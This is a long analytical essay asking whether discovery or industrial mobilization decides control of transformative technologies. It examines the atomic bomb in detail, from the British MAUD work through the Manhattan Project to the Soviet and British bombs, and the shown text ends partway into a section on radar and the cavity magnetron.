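# Whether scientific leads or industrial mobilization decide control of transformative technologies

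## The question, the terms and the rival explanations

Britain had the first serious project to build an atomic bomb. The United States had the bomb.

The case raises a general question. When a technology changes what states or companies can do, does control of it go to the people who make the key discovery or to the people who build the factories? Economists have studied this in product markets, where the inventor sometimes fails while a latecomer prospers, and scholars of war have studied it in arms races. The question matters again because forecasters tend to assume an answer when they predict who would control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those who think a research lead of a few months could settle the matter assume that discovery decides control, while those who count chips and power stations assume that production does. The atomic bomb, radar, the jet engine and the semiconductor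 offer some evidence because, in each case, those who knew first and those who went on to produce the most were at some point different people.

### Terms

A scientific lead means knowing how to do something important before others know how. Industrial mobilization means committing enough money, labor, materials and organization to produce a technology in quantity. The two overlap in practice, because engineers learn much of what they need to know during production.

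Control of a technology has four parts, which different people or organizations may hold. Someone decides how to use it, for instance whether to drop the bomb. Someone owns production, meaning the plants and the right to run them. Someone sets the terms of access through prices, licenses or conditions of service. And someone may be able to keep rivals from making the technology at all.

Who controls the Starlink satellite network depends on which kind of control is meant. Ukraine's armed forces have depended on it for battlefield communications, and Ukrainian commanders decide what to use it for. But a private American company owns the satellites, and *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive has curtailed Ukrainian access several times in ways that affected battlefield strategy. Owning the network does not, however,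 give the company power to stop another state from launching its own.

### The case for the first inventor

The simplest answer to the general question is that the first inventor wins. More carefully stated, an inventor who has no factory at the time of the discovery will still win if nobody else can copy it before the inventor has one. Without that condition, the claim is easy to refute, since some inventors died poor.

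David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* is better known for explaining why inventors lose, but it also sets out the conditions under which they win. These depend on appropriability, or how far an inventor can keep others from copying, whether by patents, secrecy or sheer difficulty. Where appropriability is tight, the inventor can license the technology, or can buy and build plants without bidding against imitators for them. The inventor also has time to correct a bad first design. In Teece's example, a firm that licenses a petrochemical process has to keep buying the catalyst from the process's inventor, because the catalyst works by its physical structure and analyzing that structure does not reveal how to produce it. A licensee that breaks the contract may lose its supply and have to close its plant, so the inventor can set the terms of access to the industry without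 owning any plants in it.

Much the same reasoning applies to states. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) observed in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the first country to use a technology keeps its edge when the technology spreads slowly, and that the advantage shrinks when others can adopt it fast. If the first-inventor view is right, whoever makes the discovery first should gain control and keep it for about as long as the secret lasts, and money and factories should come afterwards. A case in which an inventor lost control even though nobody had copied its knowledge would be strong evidence against this view.

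But this condition seldom holds. Teece himself regarded tight appropriability as the exception, since competitors can "invent around" many patents at modest cost. Stanford University lists several ways a national lead can leak to other countries, including offshore manufacturing, licensing, open-source collaboration and theft, and concludes that even purely American inventions are unlikely to stay under exclusively American control for long.

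### Where copying is easy

Teece's better-known argument deals with this more common situation. His original paper, *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), tries to explain why innovating firms often earn little from their innovations while customers, imitators and others in the industry benefit.

He defines an innovation as know-how that is partly written down and partly tacit. People learn the tacit part by doing and cannot fully pass it on in documents. Know-how earns nothing by itself. Somebody has to manufacture, sell and repair the product, and the factories, supply chains, customers and skills needed for this are the invention's complementary assets.

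Those assets matter little while a technology is young, because several designs compete, volumes are small and makers get by with general-purpose equipment. Then one design comes to dominate, as the Model T did among cars and the DC-3 among aircraft. Competition shifts to price, makers invest in specialized tooling, and their costs fall with scale and practice. If copying is easy, the inventor's rivals have the core technology by this point, and they may have improved on the design before the market settled. From then on, access to the complementary assets separates one firm from another.

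How hard it is to get that access depends on the kind of asset. Generic assets are easy to obtain. For example, a company can have a new running shoe made on ordinary machinery, apart from the molds for the soles. Specialized assets are harder to obtain because whoever builds them may lose the investment if the product fails. Suppliers hesitate to take that risk, so the inventor cannot simply contract for these assets, and firms that already own them can demand a high price. Teece reasons that if incumbents had a complete monopoly over the specialized assets and the invention were easy to copy, they could capture all of the profit.

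His main illustration is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, invented it, and EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than hospitals were used to, and they needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and could supply both. They also found they could take the scanner apart and copy its essentials. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the market lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. That year the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a rescue by another company.

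The IBM personal computer of 1981 is the opposite case. Its design was ordinary and most of its parts were off-the-shelf, but IBM's name reassured retailers and software writers, and by mid-1983 about 3,000 hardware and software products existed for it.

Teece chose these cases because he knew how they had ended, and they involved other factors. In 1977, for example, new federal rules required hospitals to get official approval to buy scanners, which sharply cut the market just as EMI was losing its lead. Teece was also explaining profit, which is not the same as control. IBM earned well from its computer, but the open design that attracted software writers also let other firms build compatible machines, and IBM lost its dominance of the market it had created.

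Still, the argument also applies to states, as Teece himself argued. Unless it can protect its inventions, a country that is good at research but poor at manufacturing will lose much of the gain from them to foreigners. His example was color television. RCA did the most to develop it, but RCA and its American licensees could not match foreign manufacturers. Governments can also create a complementary asset by decree. If a government closes the home market to a foreign inventor's goods and investment, the inventor has little choice but to license the technology to local firms.

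The prediction is therefore that where copying is easy and the plants are specialized, control should shift from the inventor to the owner of the plants soon after the design settles. It should shift fastest where production depends on a bottleneck input, meaning a scarce material, machine or component without which nobody can produce the technology. Stanford University cites nuclear weapons as an example, because for most of their history the main obstacle for states seeking them has been getting fissile material, and knowledge has mattered less.

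### What armed forces have to change

Horowitz developed his adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, to explain how armies adopt new technology. Armies do not compete on price, so they can ignore a new weapon for years without going bankrupt. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms, industries and countries. Horowitz explains the diffusion of major military innovations by the money and organizational capital that adopters need. The money is chiefly the cost of each unit, which matters less if the technology also has civilian uses. Organizational capital is his term for the capacity to change doctrine, training and careers. He estimates it from how broadly a military conceives of its task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is, assuming that old organizations are rigid.

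*Book Review*, from the Yale Review of International Studies, lays out the definite predictions that come from combining the two factors. Expensive innovations reinforce the existing balance of power, while cheap ones threaten it. Innovations that require much reorganization give the first mover a longer advantage. In Horowitz's cases, aircraft carriers are costly and organizationally difficult, nuclear weapons are costly but organizationally easy, battleships fall in the middle on both counts, and suicide terrorism is cheap but organizationally difficult.

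Neither discovery nor industrial capacity explains which navies mastered the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, and Britain was among the world's great shipbuilders. But the Royal Navy was also the world's best at using battleships, and it first valued carriers for the aircraft that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could launch its own attacks. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed. On Horowitz's account, an inventor's success with the previous technology can therefore make it harder to exploit the new one.

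He applied the same reasoning to AI in 2018 but did not settle on an answer. If commercial firms drove the technology, he expected it to spread quickly and being first to matter little. If only the richest companies and countries could afford the necessary computing power, he thought the leaders' advantage could last.

Organizational capital is a weak point in the theory. The YRIS review objects that Horowitz never properly defines it, which makes it tempting to infer a state's capacity from its success. The reviewer also cites North Korea, which has nuclear weapons despite being among the poorest countries in the world, as a sign that strong enough motivation can make up for a lack of means. Another objection is that Horowitz records whether a state adopts an innovation but not how much of it the state builds, so the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both count as having rifles. This objection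 bears more directly on industrial mobilization, since quantity may decide a long war.

### Whether copying has become harder

The explanations so far all depend on how easy copying is, which may have changed over time. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. In their account, an imitator closes the gap with an innovator only if it can cheaply acquire the laboratories, skills and plants needed to use foreign knowledge, and if the knowledge itself spreads. Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. These parts can interfere with one another in so many ways that the solutions come to depend on the working habits of large engineering teams, which a spy can't photograph. Even good intelligence may be useless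 without the right machinery. Soviet agents learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, making every existing battleship obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite having neglected several of the technologies involved. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had far more help than Germany, including about fifty terabytes of data stolen from Pentagon servers by hackers, some of it designs of American stealth fighters. It also spent about $22 billion developing an engine from 2010 to 2015. Its fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with older, underpowered engines, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the American F-22.

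The two cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity, and parts of the Chinese case rest on anonymous sources or inference. For example, the paper assumes that the J-20's radar and data software must be weak because its simpler flight-control software was reportedly giving trouble. The evidence also stops in early 2019, and a program that is behind after twenty years may have caught up after thirty. The paper claims only that copying no longer takes a fraction of the money and time the innovator spent, not that China is bound to fail.

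Better evidence comes from the United States alone. In 2017, six years after the government had stopped production of the F-22, the US Air Force studied what it would take to restart it. The estimate was about $10 billion, a quarter of what it had cost to procure the original aircraft, even though secrecy was no obstacle. Some of that money would presumably have gone on tooling and suppliers, which are complementary assets, but the estimate does suggest that a country can lose the ability to make something it invented merely by ceasing to make it.

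This partly supports the first-inventor view. But the knowledge Gilli and Gilli find hard to copy is what engineers gain by designing, testing and building, often long after the original discovery, so their argument favors the first competent producer. They also deny that money alone can buy this experience, which counts against the view that mobilization is enough. They expect that spending and scale were enough for an industrial power to catch up before 1914, and that accumulated know-how has mattered more and more since. The Second World War is hard to place in either period, because weapons were already complex but car makers could still produce heavy bombers.

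Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, instead emphasizes how widely an economy adopts a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which people use and improve across many industries.

### Five questions for each case

These explanations disagree about matters of fact, so the history can tell between them if one puts the same questions to every technology:

1. Who knew first how to do it?
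2. Who committed resources on the scale that production required?
3. What was hard to copy: the idea, the tacit know-how, the plant or a bottleneck input?
4. Who held each part of control five years after the technology came into use, and who held it after twenty?
5. Did others take the knowledge, buy it or receive it as a gift?

The third question best distinguishes the theories, but it is also the easiest to answer dishonestly. Anyone who knows that the inventor lost will be inclined to say copying was easy. The evidence has to come from imitators' experience at the time, such as how long they took, what they spent and where they got stuck.

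Two dates are needed because a single one can mislead. EMI still led the American scanner market three years after entering it, but had lost the lead by the fifth year. Twenty years is long enough for a determined rival to build an industry from very little, and so to show whether an early advantage was lasting.

As for the last question, a government that shares its knowledge with a wartime ally has not been overtaken by a competitor. Its case is therefore little evidence of how long its lead would have lasted if it had kept the knowledge to itself.

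## The atomic bomb: from the British lead to the American monopoly and its end

### How Britain came to lead

The basic science behind the bomb was German and French, and it was openly published. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, physicists in exile from Nazi Germany, explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. Early in 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris showed that each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This made a chain reaction conceivable. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and feared its consequences. He asked the Paris group not to publish their results, but they did so in *Nature* that spring.

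Even so, few physicists thought a bomb was practical. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope, or form, that splits easily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a member of the Paris group, published an estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. His figure was 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a casing that reflected neutrons back, and either was too heavy for any aircraft of the time to carry.

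In early 1940, Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, were working on uranium at the University of Birmingham because, as enemy aliens, they could not join its secret radar work. They asked what would happen in pure uranium-235 if the reaction ran on fast neutrons, the kind that come straight from fission. Earlier schemes slowed the neutrons first, but a bomb built that way would heat up and fly apart before much of the uranium had split.

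In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated the critical mass of uranium-235 in a few lines. A sphere of the metal becomes critical when its radius is about 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter and a cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10⁻²³ square centimeters. This gave a mean free path of 2.6 centimeters, a critical radius of 2.1 centimeters and a critical mass of about 600 grams. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) found the estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. The result is very sensitive to the cross-section, which nobody had measured. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so assuming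 twice the true cross-section gives one-eighth of the true mass.

Frisch and Peierls knew much less about factories. They proposed separating the isotopes in heated tubes, and estimated that producing 100 grams a day would take 100,000 tubes, each a meter and a half long. In a covering note, they admitted that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to work out the cost, but thought it "certainly not prohibitive". Frisch later found that the method did not work with the uranium gas they had in mind.

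The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941. By then the committee had a better method of separation. The two isotopes react identically, so chemistry cannot separate them, but they differ in weight by about one percent. If engineers pump a uranium gas through fine gauze, the lighter molecules get through slightly faster, and after a great many repetitions the gas is mostly uranium-235. The MAUD Committee (1941) concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of the material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant making a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. The chemical company ICI thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

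In 1941 Britain knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one, but had very little idea what production would involve. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the American uranium-235 plants eventually cost more than forty times the British estimate. The extra money did not buy greater output. At the end of the war the plants were making enough uranium for one bomb every two months. Each bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium at 80% purity, so the plants produced a little over 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 a day.

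The idea of a fast-neutron bomb was harder to come up with than the committee expected. It had warned that its approach would probably occur "to any capable physicist", but American scientists went two years without considering it, until the British told them. Ord finds that Soviet physicists worked it out for themselves and that the Germans probably never did. Once the idea was explained, though, any competent physicist could follow it in an afternoon, so Britain's lead would last only until it shared the idea or others thought of it.

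### An offer without an answer

The British told the Americans about their work because they wanted American help, and the members of the MAUD Committee doubted that full-scale production was possible in wartime Britain. The Tizard Mission, which brought British military research to the United States in 1940, spent little time on fission, but one of its members reported that the American project was smaller than the British one and further behind.

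A committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, was then running the American project and working mostly on nuclear power. Briggs received the British reports and locked them in a safe. In late August 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who ran the Birmingham laboratory, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the committee to work only on the bomb. He said it would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the people to build it. He also won over Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, and Lawrence took the case to other leading scientists.

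Ord regards Oliphant's trip as decisive because the American commitment that followed was far larger than any other country's, but he may give it too much weight. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, a draft of the MAUD report had already reached Vannevar Bush, who directed government research for the war, and his deputy in this work, Harvard president James Conant, in July. Bush would probably have acted on it at some point even if Oliphant had stayed at home. He received the final report on 3 October and took it to President Roosevelt six days later. In November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), whose previous reports had concentrated on nuclear power, told the government that explosive fission might come to dominate military action within a few years.

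Bush and Conant offered the British a combined project in August, the same month as Oliphant's visit, but British officials did not reply. In October Roosevelt himself wrote to Churchill, proposing that they coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Churchill had approved a British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, at the end of August. He did not answer Roosevelt until December, and his friendly reply committed him to nothing. In November the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had told an American official that they were worried about American security. But the leak was on the British side, where John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked as private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September.

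Britain was never again in as strong a position as in the autumn of 1941, when it had better physics than the United States and a costed plan, and the Americans had hardly started spending.

### The reversal

After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, money was no longer a problem for the American project. British scientists who visited in early 1942 were astonished at how fast it was moving. In September the army put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

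The American effort grew far larger than the British one, especially in plant construction. Britain was spending about £430,000 a year on research and development, while the Americans were spending £8.75 million, about 20 times as much. The British engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers was building £150,000 worth of test equipment for gas diffusion, while the Americans had placed construction contracts worth £100 million, nearly 670 times as much. This second comparison is a little unfair, since the American figure covers contracts placed for every method, while the British one covers a few test units for a single method. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of that, the gap in construction would still be much wider than the gap in research.

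On 30 July 1942 Anderson warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that "unless we capitalise it quickly, we shall be outstripped". Britain still had something to bring to a merger, he wrote, but soon it would have little or nothing.

By then Bush and Conant had decided they no longer needed British help, and in October they persuaded Roosevelt to go on alone. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and saw no reason to share more than necessary. American officials also suspected the British of wanting a profitable nuclear industry after the war, because the head of Tube Alloys came from ICI. In December Roosevelt agreed to limit what the British received, even if that slowed the American work somewhat. The Americans stopped passing on information about plutonium, heavy water, electromagnetic separation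 and bomb design. They also withheld their results on fast neutrons, although the British had corrected them on that subject a year earlier.

British officials then worked out what it would take to build a bomb without the Americans. A diffusion plant producing a kilogram a day would cost up to £3 million in research and up to £50 million to build, ten times the MAUD Committee's figure for the same output. A reactor to make plutonium, the alternative material, would have to go in Canada and might take five years. The project would need 20,000 workers, many highly skilled, along with 500,000 tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity. Even £50 million was probably too little, since Ord's figures imply that the Americans spent more than £100 million building their own diffusion plant. But the need for workers, steel and power, which Britain could only take from other war production,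 ruled the project out more than the money did. The bomb would also probably have come too late for the war in Europe. The officials agreed unanimously that Britain should first approach the Americans again.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the first inventor wins. Britain's scientists were as good as before and their knowledge was still correct, but it became less useful to the United States every month as the Americans learned from their own plants.

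### What the American money bought

By the end of August 1945 the American program had cost $1.83 billion, more than 99% of it spent in the last three years. At its peak in 1944 the program took 0.4% of American GDP, and in June of that year it employed about 125,000 people, roughly one in every five hundred American workers. The program was large for a single weapon but modest within the American war effort. Ord calculates that it cost as much as nine days of the war.

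About two-thirds of the money went to construction. The site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where several plants separated uranium isotopes, accounted for 60% of the total, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for another 20%. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, came to 8%, half of which went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

Ord does not conclude from these figures that production decides control. He distinguishes insight, the sudden progress that very talented people can make, from grind, the steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy. Insight looks cheap in the accounts because scientists' salaries were low, but no country could have acquired many more first-rate physicists in the six years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war, whatever it paid. The United States had so many partly because of its universities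 and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe.

Insight could also reduce the amount of grind, and plutonium is the best example. A reactor turns some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which is a different element, so ordinary chemistry can separate it and no isotope separation is needed. The uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But plutonium starts to react so early that a simple design, which fires one piece into another, would fizzle. The designers had to crush a ball of plutonium inward with precisely shaped explosives, a technique called implosion, and Ord doubts that they would have managed it in time without three particular experts.

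During the war, the American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning the gas. Small groups in the Soviet Union and the United States got them working afterwards, using engineering techniques that already existed, and they were about fifty times as efficient as other methods. The enormous plants at Oak Ridge were therefore needed partly because nobody had yet worked out how to make centrifuges work.

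The Americans were rich enough that such gaps in their knowledge mattered much less. They did not know which separation method would work, so they tried all of them. They also pursued both uranium and plutonium because they did not know which would be ready first, and they dropped a bomb of each kind on Japan within three days. A poorer country would have had to choose and could easily have chosen wrong.

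### Why Germany never mobilized

If scientific discovery decided who got the bomb, Germany would have been the most likely to get it. Scientists in Germany discovered fission, and the war office began a secret project in April 1939, about a year before Britain formed the MAUD Committee. By July 1940, German physicists understood that a reactor could make material for a bomb. In April 1942, three months ahead of the Americans, they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed.

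A lack of industry does not explain the failure very well either. According to Ord, Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Germany could evidently pay for a huge and uncertain weapon if its leaders believed in it.

The German physicists made several mistakes, some of them serious. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. When the Germans tested graphite, they underestimated how well it did this, perhaps because their samples were impure, and they never went back to it. That left them dependent on heavy water, a rare form of water that they could get in quantity only from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war. Szilard had realized in 1939 that lumps spaced in a lattice would work much better,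 but the Germans first tried this in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

But the British also got graphite wrong, and the Americans corrected them. I think one can argue from this record that the more important failure was that German officials never received a calculation showing that a bomb could be small, with an estimated cost and date. If the Germans never considered fast neutrons, they could not have made that calculation. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, concluded after the war that the time to ask for a real expansion had been when the April 1942 result came in, but nobody asked. An accident then wrecked the prototype reactor, and the work lost priority.

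The MAUD Committee's cost estimate of £5 million was too low by a factor of forty. The error may have helped the project, because officials in 1941 could seriously consider spending £5 million but would have refused £200 million.

Ord attributes the German failure mainly to the loss of scientists. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 emigrated, and two of the refugees wrote the Birmingham memorandum. The explanation is plausible, but one case cannot separate this loss from the other causes, since a stronger group of physicists might have avoided the technical errors and also argued better for money. Whatever the cause, the German project counts against both simple theories. The country that made the discovery did not get the bomb, and its industrial capacity did not help because nobody had convinced the government to commit it.

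### What Britain got for its knowledge

By March 1943 Conant had changed his mind and wanted a few British scientists back, among them Peierls and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. The Americans already had their papers, but the builders of the diffusion plant and the bomb designers still wanted the men for their tacit knowledge. That knowledge gave Britain a little leverage, and Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt gave it more. In July the president ordered a full exchange, and on 19 August he and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943).

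Under the agreement, neither country would use the bomb against a third party, or tell a third party about it, without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, although it owned none of the plants. But the president would set the terms of any commercial benefits to Britain after the war, "in view of the heavy burden of production falling upon the United States". Scientists working on the same problems would share all their information. For the design and operation of large plants, the agreement provided only for whatever arrangements seemed necessary to finish the bomb quickly. Groves used this clause to keep the British away from Hanford and from the chemistry of plutonium.

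On 4 July 1945, Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. It never tried to refuse, so nobody knows whether the veto would have held. Stimson had disliked the clause from the start, and the two governments kept it secret from Congress.

The postwar promises did not last either. At Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) agreed in the *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. Roosevelt died the following April, and when a British representative raised the agreement in June, American officials could not find their copy. Somebody had filed it with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys" had to do with ships. Congress did not know about the agreement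 when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which barred the government from giving nuclear information to any other country. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, protested. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Arneson, summarizes the quarrel. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own project for the sake of the joint one and was entitled to the help it now needed. President Truman replied that the "full and effective cooperation" he had promised in writing in November 1945 covered only basic science, and that he had never understood it to include designs for a plutonium plant.

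The United States reopened negotiations with Britain in late 1947 largely because it needed uranium ore. During the war the two countries had jointly bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium, and from July 1946 they split new supplies equally. Britain had no plants to use its share, so it built up a stockpile while the American plants ran short. Washington wanted that stockpile and a bigger share of the Belgian Congo's output, and it got both in the settlement of January 1948. Britain also gave up what remained of its veto. In return it received an exchange of information in nine limited areas, which Arneson conceded the Americans applied more restrictively than the British wanted. Britain's supply of a scarce material had brought the Americans back to negotiations when its past contribution to the science no longer could, but Britain got little in exchange for it.

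### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had taken much of the knowledge behind the American bomb, so the Soviet project is the best case for judging whether the American monopoly rested on knowledge or on industrial facilities.

Soviet spies gathered a large amount of information about the bomb, 10,000 typewritten pages by one Soviet estimate. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium, neither of which Soviet physicists had realized. The physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which do not work without enriched uranium. Once they knew that somebody had solved the problem, they found the lattice arrangement almost immediately. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had joined the British project in 1941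 and went to Los Alamos with the British team. In October 1945 he handed over a very detailed description of the implosion bomb.

Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If so, without spies it would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951, and secrecy could have prolonged the American monopoly only slightly.

Soviet spies could not supply uranium. A graphite reactor needs about 50 tons, and in 1943 the Soviet project had a couple of tons. The American plutonium program used about 500 tons, along with 2,000 tons of very pure graphite. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore and hoped to keep it from everyone else. Soviet troops found uranium in defeated Germany, which according to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, brought forward its first plutonium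 reactor by about a year. The ore embargo could not have worked for long anyway, because low-grade uranium is common. Even with enough uranium, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors, work out how to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, and make the bomb's explosives.

Stolen plans did not let the Soviet Union build a bomb faster than the United States had, which suggests that much of the work lay beyond the design. The Americans took three years from their full commitment in September 1942 to a finished bomb, and they had to invent most of it on the way. The Soviet government greatly expanded its program right after Hiroshima and then took four years, with the design largely in hand. War damage and the shortage of uranium ore no doubt account for some of the difference.

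Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could work, and that may have been more useful to other governments than anything spies stole. Before August 1945, every government had to decide whether to spend a fortune on something that might not work. Ord compares this to an auction in which the losing bidders also have to pay. Within a week of Hiroshima, the Americans published an official account of much of the project, partly to make clear what remained secret, though by then it contained little that was new to the Soviets.

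### The British bomb and the return to partnership

After the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American atomic research, a small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, began by writing down what he knew about the American implosion design and dividing the job of reproducing it into separate tasks. Britain thus still benefited from the wartime partnership through the knowledge of the people who had taken part. But that knowledge had gaps where Groves had kept the British out, especially in plutonium metallurgy. Britain tested its bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, almost six years after the decision and just over seven years after Hiroshima.

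Britain shared its atomic research with the Americans, but its postwar project suggests that secrecy would not have kept it ahead. In peacetime, with people who had seen a bomb built and with proof that it would work, Britain needed nearly six years. A wartime project that began in earnest in 1941 would hardly have been faster, and so could not have produced a bomb much before 1947. The Americans were slow before the MAUD report reached them, but Britain would have finished first only if they had delayed for another two years or more. Britain probably brought the American bomb forward by sharing its research, but it is much less likely that it gave up the chance to build one first.

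Congress did not relax the McMahon Act until 1958, when a defense agreement restored the exchange of nuclear information with Britain. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had frightened Washington into valuing its allies more. Truman had refused in 1946 when Britain asked for help based on its past contributions. By 1958 Britain had its own plants and weapons, so the United States had less left to withhold. The partnership was still unequal. Britain bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines, which entered service in 1968, and so depended on the United States for the means of delivering its own warheads.

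### Four years, or longer?

Whether mobilization won the United States lasting control depends on which part of control one has in mind. It kept its plants, and from January 1948 no ally had a formal say over how it used its bombs. It also decided for more than a decade what Britain could learn, and continued to set the terms afterwards. But it kept the Soviet Union from making a bomb for only four years, and by 1965, twenty years after Hiroshima, five countries had tested one. Ord's dates for the main weapons show how the others followed:

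| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 (bought from the United States) | 1985 | 1971 |

The American monopoly also rested on a small production capacity. Shortly after the war, the Americans expected to be able to make six uranium bombs and ten to twelve plutonium bombs a year. They might still have used these to threaten the Soviet Union into stopping its program, but they chose not to. The four years therefore show how long the lead lasted when the United States did not try to enforce it. A more ruthless government might have kept the monopoly longer, or started another war.

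Every country that got the bomb had to build the plants for it, including the one that had stolen the design. In that sense, industrial mobilization decided who had the weapon. But it did not keep others out, because another large state could also mobilize once it knew a bomb was possible. The later rows of the table suggest that mobilizing also gets easier. The Soviet Union was four years behind with the fission bomb and one year behind with the fusion bomb, or three if one discounts its 1953 test, which drew most of its power from fission. It was again a year behind with intercontinental missiles. By then it already had reactors, laboratories and trained engineers, so it did not have to start each race without them.

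## Radar: the British magnetron and American production

In the 1930s Britain, Germany, the United States and several other countries developed radar, which finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Each worked in secret, without knowing how far the others had got. When British and American officials compared equipment in September 1940, they found that a British coastal radar and a US Navy set were nearly identical and used the same frequency. German sets were at least as good as either. Britain was ahead mainly in organization, because the Royal Air Force had built a system of control rooms that passed radar reports quickly to its fighter squadrons.

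No country therefore had much of a scientific lead in radar as a whole. But in 1940 Britain took the lead in one component, a tube called the cavity magnetron, and within months it gave the tube to the United States.

### Why radar needed a new tube

Britain's chain of coastal radar stations used wavelengths of 10 to 13 meters. The stations could detect an aircraft at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away, but their antennas hung from steel towers 360 feet high. Night fighters and escort ships needed much smaller antennas.

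The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, a dish 75 centimeters across gives a beam about 8 degrees wide. The airborne sets that Britain was testing in 1939 worked at 1.5 meters and would have needed an antenna more than 11 meters across to produce the same beam. With the small antennas that an aircraft could carry, they sent energy in all directions, and the echo from the ground hid any target farther away than the fighter's height, which was about two miles for a fighter at 10,000 feet.

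Engineers in several countries understood the advantage of short waves but could not generate them with enough power. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power. The best American tube at 10 centimeters, the klystron, produced ten watts at most. Oliphant, whose Birmingham laboratory had a contract from the British navy, wanted a kilowatt. The magnetron that Britain sent to America produced ten kilowatts in short pulses, enough to give a radar more than five times the range it would have with the klystron, other things being equal.

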